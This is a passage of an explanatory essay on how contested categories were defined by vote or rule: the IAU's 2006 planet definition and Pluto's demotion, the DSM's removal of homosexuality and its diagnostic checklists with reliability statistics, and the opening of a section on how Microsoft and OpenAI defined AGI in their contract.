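The committee also proposed a poor name, "plutons", for Pluto and similar bodies. Geologists already used that word for a kind of rock formation, and in several languages it is the name of Pluto itself. Gingerich admitted that the committee had thought the word was rare because two spell-checkers did not recognise it.

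The executive lost a second straw poll on 22 August and abandoned its draft. By the morning of 24 August it had a new text, which members voted on that afternoon. Under this text, a planet (a) orbits the Sun, (b) has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and (c) "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". A dwarf planet meets the first two conditions, fails the third and is not a satellite. Everything else that orbits the Sun, apart from satellites, is a small Solar System body.

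The executive had divided the text into four resolutions.

| Resolution | What it proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | The definitions of planet, dwarf planet and small Solar System body | Passed by a large majority, which nobody counted |
| 5B | Putting "classical" before "planet", so that dwarf planets would also be planets | Failed, with 91 in favour |
| 6A | Classing Pluto as a dwarf planet and as the prototype of a new category | Passed, 237 to 157 |
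| 6B | Calling that category "plutonian objects" | Failed, 183 to 186 |

The vote of 237 to 157 was on Resolution 6A, though it is easily mistaken for the vote on the definition of a planet. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of those present supported the definition. The IAU press release lists 17 abstentions on 6A, while the minutes in the IAU's *Twenty Sixth General Assembly* (2008) list 30. The minutes are probably right, because 30 abstentions bring the total to 424, the reported turnout.

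Pluto might have remained a planet if Resolution 5B had passed, because "planet" would have been a general term covering eight classical planets and a growing number of dwarf planets. After 5B failed, some people still found the wording ambiguous. In a guide for teachers, the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) quoted Iwan Williams, who had served on both committees, as saying that you could answer the question of whether Pluto is a planet with "No, it is a dwarf planet" or "yes, it is a dwarf planet!"

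### Did enough people vote?

In August 2006, 424 of the IAU's 9,785 members voted, or 4.3 per cent. Members could vote only in person, on the last afternoon of the meeting. Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto and had sat on the first panel, still objects to the low turnout, which he put at about 5 per cent in Science Friday's *NASA Wants to Make Pluto a Planet Again by Trump Decree*.

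The people who voted had chosen to come to Prague and stay until the end, and most planetary scientists were not there, so the result may not reflect what most IAU members thought. Even a sample this small would have been convincing if it were random. If 90 per cent of 424 randomly chosen members had supported the definition, nobody could reasonably doubt that most members did too. The Space Review defended the vote, arguing that those present had heard a week of arguments, which members voting by e-mail would have missed, and that some had consulted colleagues at home.

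Richard French, who chaired the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences and saw the proceedings, thought the IAU had followed its own rules but could probably have been more open. He was much less sure that more openness would have changed the result. His doubt seems fair for the membership as a whole, given the size of the majority. What planetary scientists alone would have decided is harder to judge, because the first panel, made up of specialists, had failed to agree after more than a year.

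### What a body is, or what it does in its orbit

The committee's draft and the final text rest on different ideas of how to classify a body. Binzel and Stern classify it by its own properties. Stern saw "dwarf planet" as only a term for size, and points out that the Sun is a dwarf star but still a star. A geologist who studies Pluto's mountains and glaciers also has little reason to care how much debris shares its orbit.

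The final text classifies a body partly by its role in the system around it, so a body can stop being a planet by moving. Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, accepts this even for Earth, which would not count as a planet if it orbited the Sun at 400 times its present distance. He defends this by pointing out that scientists often classify by context. For example, an asteroid becomes a meteorite when it lands, and magma becomes lava when it reaches the surface.

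Metzger and colleagues define planets by their geological complexity, so they count large moons as planets. Margot and colleagues answer in their 2024 paper that a moon's orbit often explains its geology. Io, for example, would have no active volcanoes if it orbited the Sun instead of Jupiter. This is a good reason for geologists to keep track of what a body orbits, but it doesn't settle how to use the word "planet", because Io could be both a planet and a moon.

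Astronomers could also classify objects by their history. Whales look like fish, but biologists classify them as mammals because of their ancestry. Wong (2026) uses this comparison to defend Pluto's exclusion in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*. History is difficult to observe, though, and Margot kept theories of planet formation out of his criterion because they might be incomplete or wrong.

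### Putting a number on "cleared"

Read literally, the third condition would leave the Solar System with fewer than eight planets, because asteroids share Jupiter's orbit and cross Earth's. Brown replied in 2006 that the concept mattered more than "a lawyerly reading of the definition", since the difference between the eight planets and everything else was enormous. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated that Mars has about 5,100 times the mass of all the other material in its orbital zone, while Pluto has about 7 per cent of the mass of the rest of its zone.

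Soter's measure requires a census of the neighbours, which astronomers can't carry out around other stars. The ratio Π, introduced earlier, avoids the census because it needs only the masses of the body and its star and the distance between them. Margot derived it as follows:

1. Each time a small object passes the larger body, gravity changes the energy of its orbit a little, up or down. The size of the change is proportional to the larger body's mass.
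2. The changes are effectively random and partly cancel, so an energy change ten times the typical size takes about a hundred orbits.
3. To clear its zone, the larger body must change the small object's energy enough to move it about 3.5 Hill radii away. The Hill radius is roughly the distance within which a body's gravity dominates over the star's.
4. Multiplying the number of orbits by the length of each one gives the clearing time. For Earth this is about a million years.

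Margot then required the clearing time to be shorter than the star's stable lifetime, about 10 billion years for the Sun. Solving for mass gives the smallest body that can clear a given orbit:

m_clear = 0.00124 × a^(9/8)

Here m_clear is in Earth masses and a is the distance from the Sun in units of Earth's distance. At Earth's distance the required mass is 0.00124 Earth masses. Earth has about 807 times that, which is the value of Π given earlier. Pluto's average distance is 39.5, and 39.5^(9/8) is about 62.5, so a body there needs 0.0775 Earth masses. Pluto has 0.0022, so its Π is 0.028, and it would need about 35 times its actual mass to qualify. By the same formula, Pluto would take more than a trillion years to clear its zone.

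The formula can also be used to check an objection from Mark Sykes, who organised a protest against the IAU's decision. He complained that a body the size of Mars would not count as a planet if it orbited beyond Pluto. Under the formula, Mars would count as a planet at Pluto's distance from the Sun, but not beyond about 53 times Earth's distance.

Margot's choices of clearing zone and time limit are somewhat arbitrary, but the results hardly depend on them. If a body had only a tenth of the star's lifetime to clear its zone, it would need about six times the mass, and every classification would stay the same. Mars, which has the lowest Π of the eight planets, has 54 times the mass required under Margot's original choices. The derivation assumes circular orbits and leaves out effects such as gas drag.

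The roundness condition is vague too. Mercury's shape does not strictly meet it, although the IAU lists Mercury as a planet in a footnote. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) reviews proposals for the smallest mass that makes a body round, which range from about 3 × 10^19 kilograms for icy bodies to about 10^21 kilograms. Margot suggested dropping the condition because almost any body heavy enough to clear its orbit would be round.

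### What the clustering found

In 2024 Margot and colleagues used k-means clustering to try to find the groups without deciding in advance where they lay. This method sorts data into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each are as close together as possible. A separate score indicated how many groups fitted the data best.

They began with the orbital distances of the 35 most massive bodies in the Solar System, excluding the Sun, each measured from the body it orbits. The method separated the moons from the bodies that orbit the Sun, which is not very surprising because moons stay close to their planets. Another statistical test gave only slightly more support to two groups than to four.

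Next they grouped the 18 bodies that orbit the Sun directly by mass. Two groups, the eight planets and everything else, fitted about as well as three, which also separated the giant planets from the rocky ones. When they used Π instead of mass, two groups fitted best, again the eight planets and the rest.

The researchers emphasise that they designed no part of the method to exclude any particular body. That is true of the algorithm, but they also chose what to measure. A clear gap in Π is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks clearing an orbit is irrelevant. The result for mass is better evidence, because mass is a property of the body itself and even Stern's side doesn't object to measuring it. All of this evidence comes from one planetary system, as the researchers also warn.

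They offered two definitions. The longer one keeps the IAU's approach but replaces its vague phrases with formulas. The shorter one requires a planet to orbit a star, a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass) or the remnant of a star, and to have a mass between 10^23 kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Mercury's mass is about three times the lower limit, and Eris's is about one-sixth of it. The upper limit is roughly the mass at which deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, begins to fuse.

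With the shorter definition, anyone who can estimate a body's mass can classify it. Training compute is attractive as a threshold for AI models for the same reason. The definition no longer depends on distance, but it still depends on what a body orbits. Jupiter's moons Ganymede and Callisto and Saturn's moon Titan are all heavier than 10^23 kilograms, and the definition excludes them only because they orbit planets.

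Margot and one of his co-authors, Brett Gladman, also sent the IAU a draft resolution to repair the 2006 definition. UCLA SETI's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution* reproduces the replies. In February 2024 the president of the IAU's planetary division wrote that it did not agree with the resolution in that form and wanted members to discuss it and reach a consensus before any vote. The IAU's president later said that the executive had never received it. The draft did not reach the 2024 assembly, whereas in 2006 the executive had put the definition to a vote on the day its text was finished.

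### Planets around other stars

Because the 2006 definition refers to the Sun, it does not cover the roughly 6,000 planets astronomers have found around other stars. The IAU left these exoplanets for later and adopted a separate working definition in 2018. Under that definition, an exoplanet must orbit a star, a brown dwarf or a stellar remnant, and must have less than 13 times Jupiter's mass and less than about a twenty-fifth of the mass of the object it orbits.

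The working definition of an exoplanet takes its minimum mass from the 2006 conditions, which contain no numbers, so exoplanets have no stated minimum. This has had little practical effect so far. Margot and colleagues calculated Π for 5,443 exoplanets, and all of them passed, with a lowest value of about 85. Telescopes find heavy planets more easily than light ones, so there may be borderline cases that nobody has detected yet.

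Other borderline cases have turned up. In July 2026 astronomers reported a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, which in turn orbits a star. They are unsure whether to call it a planet or a moon, according to National Geographic. Other worlds have escaped from their stars and now orbit nothing, and the IAU's working group on exoplanets does not count those as planets.

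### Who uses the definition?

About 300 scientists, nearly all of them based in the United States, signed a petition against the IAU's 2006 definition. They said they would not use it and called for a better one. The petition gave no arguments, and one signatory told The Space Review that he had signed fairly lightly and thought the matter "a tempest in a teapot". The organisers hoped to hold a conference in 2007 that would produce a more representative consensus. The IAU has not replaced the definition.

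Teachers and textbook publishers adapted quickly to eight planets. Some planetary scientists follow the IAU definition, and others use one of several geophysical definitions, which classify bodies by their own properties, as the paper by Metzger and colleagues does. The petition is weak evidence of which definition its 300 signers later used in their papers. Few papers depend on the definition, because an author can refer to "Pluto" or "Titan" by name. Kevin Hoy, a doctoral student in Chile, told National Geographic that people appeal to the IAU's definition but that he doesn't think "anyone's really a big fan".

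The IAU has done little with the dwarf planet category it created. In a footnote to the 2006 resolution, it promised a process for deciding which borderline bodies belonged. In 2008 it adopted a rule that any sufficiently bright body beyond Neptune would be named through a special procedure, on the assumption that it was probably a dwarf planet. The rule used brightness as a proxy for size, and size as a proxy for roundness. Only two more bodies, Haumea and Makemake, have qualified, bringing the official list to five, although astronomers know of many other candidates.

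### The campaign of 2026

On 28 April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he was "very much in the camp of make Pluto a planet again". Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet* reported that NASA was preparing scientific papers on this. Smithsonian Magazine's *Could Pluto Once Again Be Considered a Planet?* reported that one of his reasons was to get Tombaugh the credit he deserved, which has nothing to do with classification. Isaacman was at the hearing to defend a budget that would cut NASA's spending on science by 46 per cent, as Wong points out.

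NASA cannot change the IAU's definition. It could call Pluto a planet in its own publications, since the IAU's resolutions are not binding, but it would then have to decide which other bodies to call planets. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, counts more than 100 possible additions, including the Moon.

Brown replied on the twentieth anniversary of the vote in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet* (Brown, 2026). He had supported the 2006 decision even though it meant that his own discovery would not count as the tenth planet. He asks readers whether the Moon is a planet. Nearly everyone will say no, but the Moon is round, is 50 per cent larger than Pluto and once had volcanoes that erupted real lava, so the usual geological reasons for calling Pluto a planet apply to it at least as well. Anyone who excludes the Moon does so because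 of what it orbits, and so accepts that orbits matter. Brown calculates that without any orbital condition, one asteroid, at least 17 moons and between 10 and 200 Kuiper Belt bodies, seven of which he discovered, would become planets.

The argument works against people who want to classify only by a body's own properties and still exclude the Moon, but not against Metzger and colleagues, who accept large moons as planets. It also doesn't show that a planet must have cleared its orbit. The committee's 2006 draft excluded the Moon because it is a satellite and kept Pluto. Someone could consistently hold that view today if they also accepted Ceres, Eris and probably dozens of other bodies as planets.

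The campaign to restore Pluto's status as a planet was still going in September 2026, when Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast* (2026) described a renewed push. The 2006 definition remains in force. IAU members vote on resolutions at General Assemblies, and the next assembly is in 2027.

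## How did psychiatrists turn diagnoses into checklists?

Psychiatrists voted on a disputed classification 32 years before the astronomers did. The first edition of the DSM (1952) listed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and DSM-II (1968) kept it as a "sexual deviation". In December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association removed it, and in 1974 the members upheld that decision in a postal ballot. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who wrote the case for removal, needed a general account of what makes any condition a disorder. He then led the work on the third edition, DSM-III (1980), which gave the diagnoses their checklists.

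### The case for removal

Psychiatrists who considered homosexuality an illness mostly relied on what they saw in their patients. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) points out that people who go to a psychiatrist are a skewed sample, and some other theories came from studies of prisoners. Sex researchers studied people outside clinics and prisons. Alfred Kinsey's team surveyed thousands of people and reported homosexual activity in 37 per cent of men, far more than psychiatrists expected. The anthropologist Clellan Ford and the psychologist Frank Beach found that some societies did not prohibit homosexual behaviour and that other animals engaged in it. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared psychological test results from 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men.

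Hooker's study was small, but it was the most relevant of the three. Whether a condition is common has little bearing on whether it is a disorder, since tooth decay is common too. But many psychiatrists believed that all gay men were severely disturbed, and a few dozen well-adjusted gay men were enough to refute that.

Most American psychiatrists ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The Association responded by giving the activists places on its panels. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke in disguise, as "Dr H. Anonymous", about the discrimination gay psychiatrists faced from colleagues. Spitzer, a member of the committee responsible for the DSM, went to a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists. According to Zachar and Kendler, he later said he had come to see them as underdogs and wanted to help them. The protests explain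 why the Association took up the question when it did, but they have no bearing on whether Hooker's results were right.

In a June 1973 paper included in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Spitzer proposed that a psychiatric disorder must either "regularly cause subjective distress" or regularly come with some general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexual people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself did not qualify. His opponents thought that heterosexuality was the best way to function and that anything less was a disorder. Spitzer answered that by this standard the manual would also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism, racism and vegetarianism.

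He added that removing the diagnosis did not mean calling homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality. Psychiatrists who disagreed on those questions could still support his proposal, much as people with different concepts of death could support the UDDA.

### The votes

Accounts differ on how the proposal was approved. Drescher writes that the Association's nomenclature committee agreed with Spitzer and that other committees then accepted its work. Zachar and Kendler write that Spitzer expected to lose in the nomenclature committee and bypassed it. The Association's document lists approvals by its reference committee, its assembly and its trustees, but none by the nomenclature committee, which fits Zachar and Kendler's account better. Thirteen trustees voted for the change, two abstained and four were absent, according to Time's *The Sexes*.

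About 200 psychiatrists, many of them psychoanalysts, then petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. Schmeck (1974) reported in *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* that 5,854 members voted for the trustees and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions. The trustees won 58 per cent of the ballots, the figure that accounts of the referendum usually give. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, gives the number of eligible voters as 17,910. Turnout was therefore 56 per cent, not the quarter that opponents later claimed, and far higher than in the IAU's vote on Pluto.

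The opponents had a better complaint about the campaign. Five of the Association's leading figures had signed a letter urging members to support the trustees, and the letter did not mention that the National Gay Task Force had conceived it and raised $3,000 to print and post it. Judd Marmor, one of the signatories, conceded that the task force should have identified itself, but said the letter expressed the signatories' own views. The letter could have changed the result only if it won over more than a thousand people, which is more than one in six of those who voted for the trustees.

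Drescher stresses that members voted on whether to support the trustees' decision, not on whether homosexuality was an illness. The difference is small in practice, because anyone who thought it was an illness had an obvious reason to vote against the trustees. Drescher also points out that the people who later complained about deciding science by a vote were the ones who had asked for the vote.

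Psychiatrists still disagreed after the ballot. Four years later a medical journal sent a questionnaire to 10,000 members of the Association, and Time's *Sexes* reported that 69 per cent of the first 2,500 to reply called homosexuality "usually a pathological adaptation". Early respondents may be unusual, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. If 69 per cent is even roughly right, many psychiatrists had accepted the new classification without changing their minds about homosexuality, as Spitzer's argument allowed them to do.

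### From one category to a definition

Spitzer had proposed a definition for the whole manual, but the Association applied it to only one entry. He noted that mild voyeurism might also fail to meet the definition, but voyeurism stayed in the manual. The Association also kept the general description of sexual deviations, which still covered anyone whose sexual interests were not mainly in the opposite sex. In a footnote to the next printing, it acknowledged that this description was "inconsistent with the change in thinking" but left it unchanged for the time being.

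Because the definition treated distress as enough for a disorder, the Association also created a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for homosexual people who were unhappy about their orientation. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height had a disorder too. The Association dropped the last version of the diagnosis in 1987. By then, Spitzer had described the 1973 outcome as a compromise in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* and argued that the real dispute was over a value judgement about heterosexuality.

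DSM-III was the first edition of the DSM to formally define mental disorder. Telles-Correia, Saraiva and Gonçalves (2018), in *Mental Disorder*, say the definition was written partly to justify the 1973 decision and partly to answer critics who said that mental illness was a myth and that psychiatrists were enforcing social norms. The definition required a pattern of behaviour or psychological symptoms that typically came with distress or disability. It added that there was "an inference" of underlying dysfunction.

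Spitzer had been reluctant to use the word "dysfunction", because it needs a definition of its own. Someone who thinks the function of sexual desire is reproduction could call homosexuality a dysfunction and restart the argument over whether it is a disorder. In 2013 DSM-5 put dysfunction first and said only that disorders are "usually" associated with distress or disability. Telles-Correia and colleagues worry that psychiatrists could again label conditions as disorders when they don't harm the people who have them.

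### From paragraphs to criteria

A general definition can help a committee decide which diagnoses belong in the manual, but clinicians can't use it to decide which patients have them. For that, they had DSM-II's short descriptions. Someone with an "inadequate personality", for example, showed "inadaptability, ineptness, poor judgment, social instability" and a lack of stamina. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, clinicians judged how closely a patient resembled the description. They found this easy, but the manual did not specify how many features a patient needed or how marked they had to be. The entries on alcohol were a partial exception because they included numbers. A patient with alcoholism who got drunk four times a year was an episodic excessive drinker, and one who got drunk more than 12 times a year was a habitual one.

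Clinicians using such descriptions often disagreed. Around 1970, a joint American and British project found that psychiatrists in the United States diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes similar findings going back to the 1950s. Drug regulation added to the pressure for sharper categories, because a 1962 amendment to American law required prescription drugs to be for specific diseases, according to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*.

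The alternative came from a small group at Washington University in St. Louis, where psychiatrists were more interested in diagnosis than most of their American colleagues. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* recounts that John Feighner, then a trainee, persuaded several senior colleagues to start meeting in 1967. In 1972 they published explicit criteria for 15 disorders, by Spitzer's count in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*. Spitzer and two colleagues developed these into the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which researchers used to select similar patients for their studies. DSM-III then brought the same approach to ordinary clinics.

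A DSM-III diagnosis usually required a minimum number of symptoms from a list, lasting for a minimum length of time. It also had exclusions. Clinicians generally did not diagnose generalised anxiety in a patient who met the criteria for schizophrenia or major depression, for example, on the theory that the more serious condition accounted for the anxiety. The manual mostly left out the causes of disorders, so a psychoanalyst and a drug researcher could use the same list.

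When the committee adopted explicit criteria, the evidence that they would make clinicians agree was mixed. Committees still had to decide what went on the lists. In *Robert Spitzer's legacy*, the British psychiatrist Tyrer (2018) recalls joking in a lecture that borderline personality disorder had got into DSM-III on the casting vote of the chairman, Spitzer. Spitzer, who was in the audience, asked him in reply whether he didn't believe in democracy.

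### Major depression as an algorithm

The diagnosis of major depressive disorder shows how the checklists work. In DSM-5 a clinician goes through roughly these steps:

1. Count the patient's symptoms from a list of nine: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, visible restlessness or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death or suicide. The patient needs at least five.
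2. Check that at least one of the five is depressed mood or loss of interest.
3. Check that the symptoms were present during the same two weeks, most of them nearly every day, and that they are a change from how the patient was before.
4. Check that they cause significant distress or impairment.
5. Rule out drugs and other medical conditions as the cause, and psychotic disorders such as schizophrenia as a better explanation.
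6. Check that the patient has never had an episode of mania or its milder form, hypomania. If there has been one, the diagnosis will usually be a bipolar disorder.

The fourth step reuses Spitzer's 1973 definition. The manual does not put a number on "significant", so two clinicians can hear the same story and answer differently.

There are 256 ways to have at least five symptoms out of nine. In 29 of them the patient has neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227 combinations that satisfy the first two steps. Two patients can qualify with only one symptom in common. One might be sad, sleepless, restless, tired and without appetite, and the other tired, uninterested in anything, guilty, unable to concentrate and suicidal.

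### Correcting for chance

To find out whether a checklist works, researchers have two clinicians diagnose the same patients and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. If a disorder is rare, two clinicians who never diagnose it will agree almost perfectly with everyone else. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

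Suppose that two clinicians each see the same 100 patients.

| | Second clinician: yes | Second clinician: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First clinician: yes** | 10 | 10 |
| **First clinician: no** | 10 | 70 |

The two clinicians agree on 80 of the 100 patients, both saying yes to 10 and no to 70. Each says yes to 20 per cent of patients. If they chose at random at that rate, both would say yes 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would say no 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 68 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

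The clinicians agreed on 80 per cent of patients, but the second diagnosed only half of the 20 whom the first had diagnosed. Kappa also depends on how common the disorder is. If both clinicians had diagnosed 40 patients, neither had diagnosed another 40, and each alone had diagnosed 10, they would still have agreed on 80 per cent, but chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.6. Helena Kraemer, a statistician on the DSM-5 task force, therefore argued that lower scores may be acceptable for rare diagnoses, according to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012).

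### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the Association tested some of its proposed criteria at seven adult and four child psychiatry centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) reports that the trials enrolled 2,246 patients, more than 86 per cent of whom had two interviews, each with a different clinician. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, which was long enough to make them independent but too short for many patients to fall ill or recover. The 279 clinicians had only the kind of training that any clinician could get once the manual was published. They interviewed patients in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist.

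The researchers wanted precise estimates, which require large random samples when a disorder is rare. If 5 per cent of a clinic's patients have a disorder, a random sample needs about 560 patients to include the 28 cases required. The researchers instead sorted patients by their existing diagnoses or symptoms, sampled about 50 from each group where they could, and weighted the results to match the clinic's population.

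*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the results, some of which appear here with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | Interval | The researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | Good |
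| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | Unacceptable |

At one of the sites, in Houston, 42 per cent of the clinic's patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, and kappa was 0.69. So if one clinician gave a patient this diagnosis, the other would give it too about 82 per cent of the time. Major depression had a rate of 36 per cent and a kappa of 0.25, so the second clinician would agree only about 52 per cent of the time.

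Some of the averages combine very different results from different sites. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. For bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. The result for post-traumatic stress disorder came from two sites that included hospitals for military veterans, where clinicians often see the condition, so other clinics may not do as well.

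Twenty-three diagnoses for adults or children had enough patients for a precise estimate of reliability, which was good or very good for 14 of them. David Kupfer, who chaired the task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that this showed clinicians were comfortable with the new criteria. The Association had said beforehand that the trials would inform its decisions but not settle them. It left mixed anxiety-depressive disorder out of the main manual but included a new childhood diagnosis, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, which had a kappa of 0.49 at one site and about 0.1 or less at the other two.

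### How much agreement is enough?

The argument over the results began before anyone had seen them, when Kraemer, Kupfer and three colleagues published a paper in January 2012 on what kappas to expect. The table compares their descriptions of kappa values with an older scale that many researchers use and with the labels in the 2013 report.

| Kappa | 1977 scale | Kraemer's team, 2012 | Field trial report, 2013 |
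|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair | Acceptable | Questionable |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate | A realistic goal | Good |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Substantial | Cause for celebration | Very good |
| Above 0.8 | Almost perfect | Almost miraculous | Excellent |

Spitzer and two colleagues who had worked with him on diagnostic criteria objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012). They pointed out that psychiatric researchers had traditionally considered any kappa below 0.4 poor. They thought any result below 0.6 should cause concern, because the DSM-III trials had achieved an overall kappa of 0.66 in patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately. A commentary in Psychiatric Times said accepting values of 0.2 to 0.4 meant going back more than 30 years, to DSM-II.

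Kraemer's team had defended its expectations by comparing psychiatry with the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately check the lining of a patient's eyelid for signs of anaemia, kappa is between 0.36 and 0.60, and for some findings from pelvic examinations it is as low as 0.07. Spitzer and his colleagues replied that another of the team's examples, a study of skin infections in children, had described its own kappas of about 0.4 as "poor". The comparison with anaemia is also weak, because a doctor who suspects anaemia can order a blood test, and psychiatrists have no equivalent for depression.

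The DSM-5 team had a stronger argument about the old figures. In a reply printed with the letter, it wrote that the DSM-III trials had let clinicians choose which patients to assess and had trusted them not to compare notes, and both practices tend to raise kappa. The numbers were also small. Only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses had 25 or more cases, and four perfect scores of 1.00 each rested on three cases or fewer. (The team was not consistent about this. Its 2013 report says that the DSM-III trials used random samples.)

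The trials used the same criteria for major depression as the previous edition, DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the 0.28. The researchers attributed it partly to how they ran the trials, especially their decision to include patients with several conditions at once, whom earlier trials had often left out. In Houston, most patients with depression, post-traumatic stress, alcohol problems or generalised anxiety had more than one of the four. If one clinician records all four and a colleague decides that post-traumatic stress explains everything, they will agree on that diagnosis and disagree on the other three. DSM-III's exclusions had hidden much of this problem by specifying which diagnosis took priority, but later editions removed many of them.

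This plausibly explains the low figure of 0.28, but clinics usually see patients with several conditions. The defence therefore gives reason to think the DSM-III and DSM-IV figures were too high, but it doesn't make 0.28 any better for a patient who needs to know whether to start treatment for depression.

The reliability of a diagnosis depends on the interview as well as the criteria. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports on 60 people who were interviewed twice. The two interviews gave the same result for major depression in 54 of the 60, a kappa of 0.77, and kappa for generalised anxiety was 0.71. As in the field trials, the diagnoses were from DSM-5, but the interviewers had set questions to ask. The group was small and was not a sample of typical clinic patients, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from the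 field trials. They do suggest that much of the disagreement in the field trials came from how each clinician questioned patients and weighed the answers, and less from the criteria.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Reliability is how consistently people apply a category, and validity is whether the category corresponds to a real condition. The field trial report uses fever to show the difference. Two nurses with thermometers will nearly always agree on who has a fever, but those patients may have influenza, malaria or an infected wound. In 1970, when homosexuality was still a diagnosis, two psychiatrists would probably have agreed on which of their patients were attracted to their own sex, but their agreement would not have been evidence that those patients were ill.

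The DSM-III committee knew this. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the committee made reliability the first goal because too little was known to establish validity, and it hoped that consistent categories would help researchers learn more. That order was reasonable, because if clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, a study of its causes will mix together people with different conditions. Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, two of the psychiatrists behind the Feighner criteria, had already listed the kinds of evidence to look for. A valid disorder should be distinct from other disorders, follow a typical course, run in families, and eventually be detectable by laboratory tests.

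*The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012) describes how, by 2012, much of that evidence counted against the boundaries between diagnoses. Patients who met the criteria for one disorder very often met them for others. Antidepressants developed for depression also worked for a range of anxiety and eating disorders. Most disorders seemed to involve many genes, with no single gene being decisive. These findings suggest that the boundaries were in the wrong places or that there were no sharp boundaries to find, though they don't show that the patients were well.

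The most prominent challenge came from the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main public funder of mental illness research in the United States. In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 came out, the institute's director, Thomas Insel, announced that it would steer its research away from DSM categories because they lacked validity. The institute already had an alternative, the Research Domain Criteria. Researchers who use this scheme start from functions such as fear, reward or working memory, and study how they vary across people, whatever their diagnoses. For example, a researcher might compare responses to threat in everyone who attends an anxiety clinic, instead of recruiting only people with generalised anxiety disorder.

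Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV and was a fierce critic of DSM-5, thought the NIMH project was a reason to change the manual as little as possible. He argued that until the research produced results, clinicians should mostly keep the existing categories and remember their faults. He said he had wanted DSM-IV to be a useful document that would "create the fewest problems for patients", and he did not claim that it described nature correctly. Insel accepted part of this. In May 2013 he and the Association's president-elect, Jeffrey Lieberman, said in a joint statement that the DSM, along with the World Health Organization's classification, was still the best information available for diagnosing patients. NIMH's Research Domain Criteria had no list of symptoms that clinicians could use to diagnose depression.

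## How have contracts defined artificial general intelligence?

Psychiatrists kept using the DSM partly because nobody had a better manual, but companies that write AGI into a contract don't have even a flawed standard to use. In the best-known case, Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed in 2019 that some of Microsoft's rights would depend on whether AGI existed. They reportedly changed the test in 2023, added a panel of judges in 2025, and appear to have dropped the condition in April 2026.

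### From mission statement to contract

The wording began in OpenAI's Charter, a mission statement published in April 2018, which described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In exchange, Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing infrastructure, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

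The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

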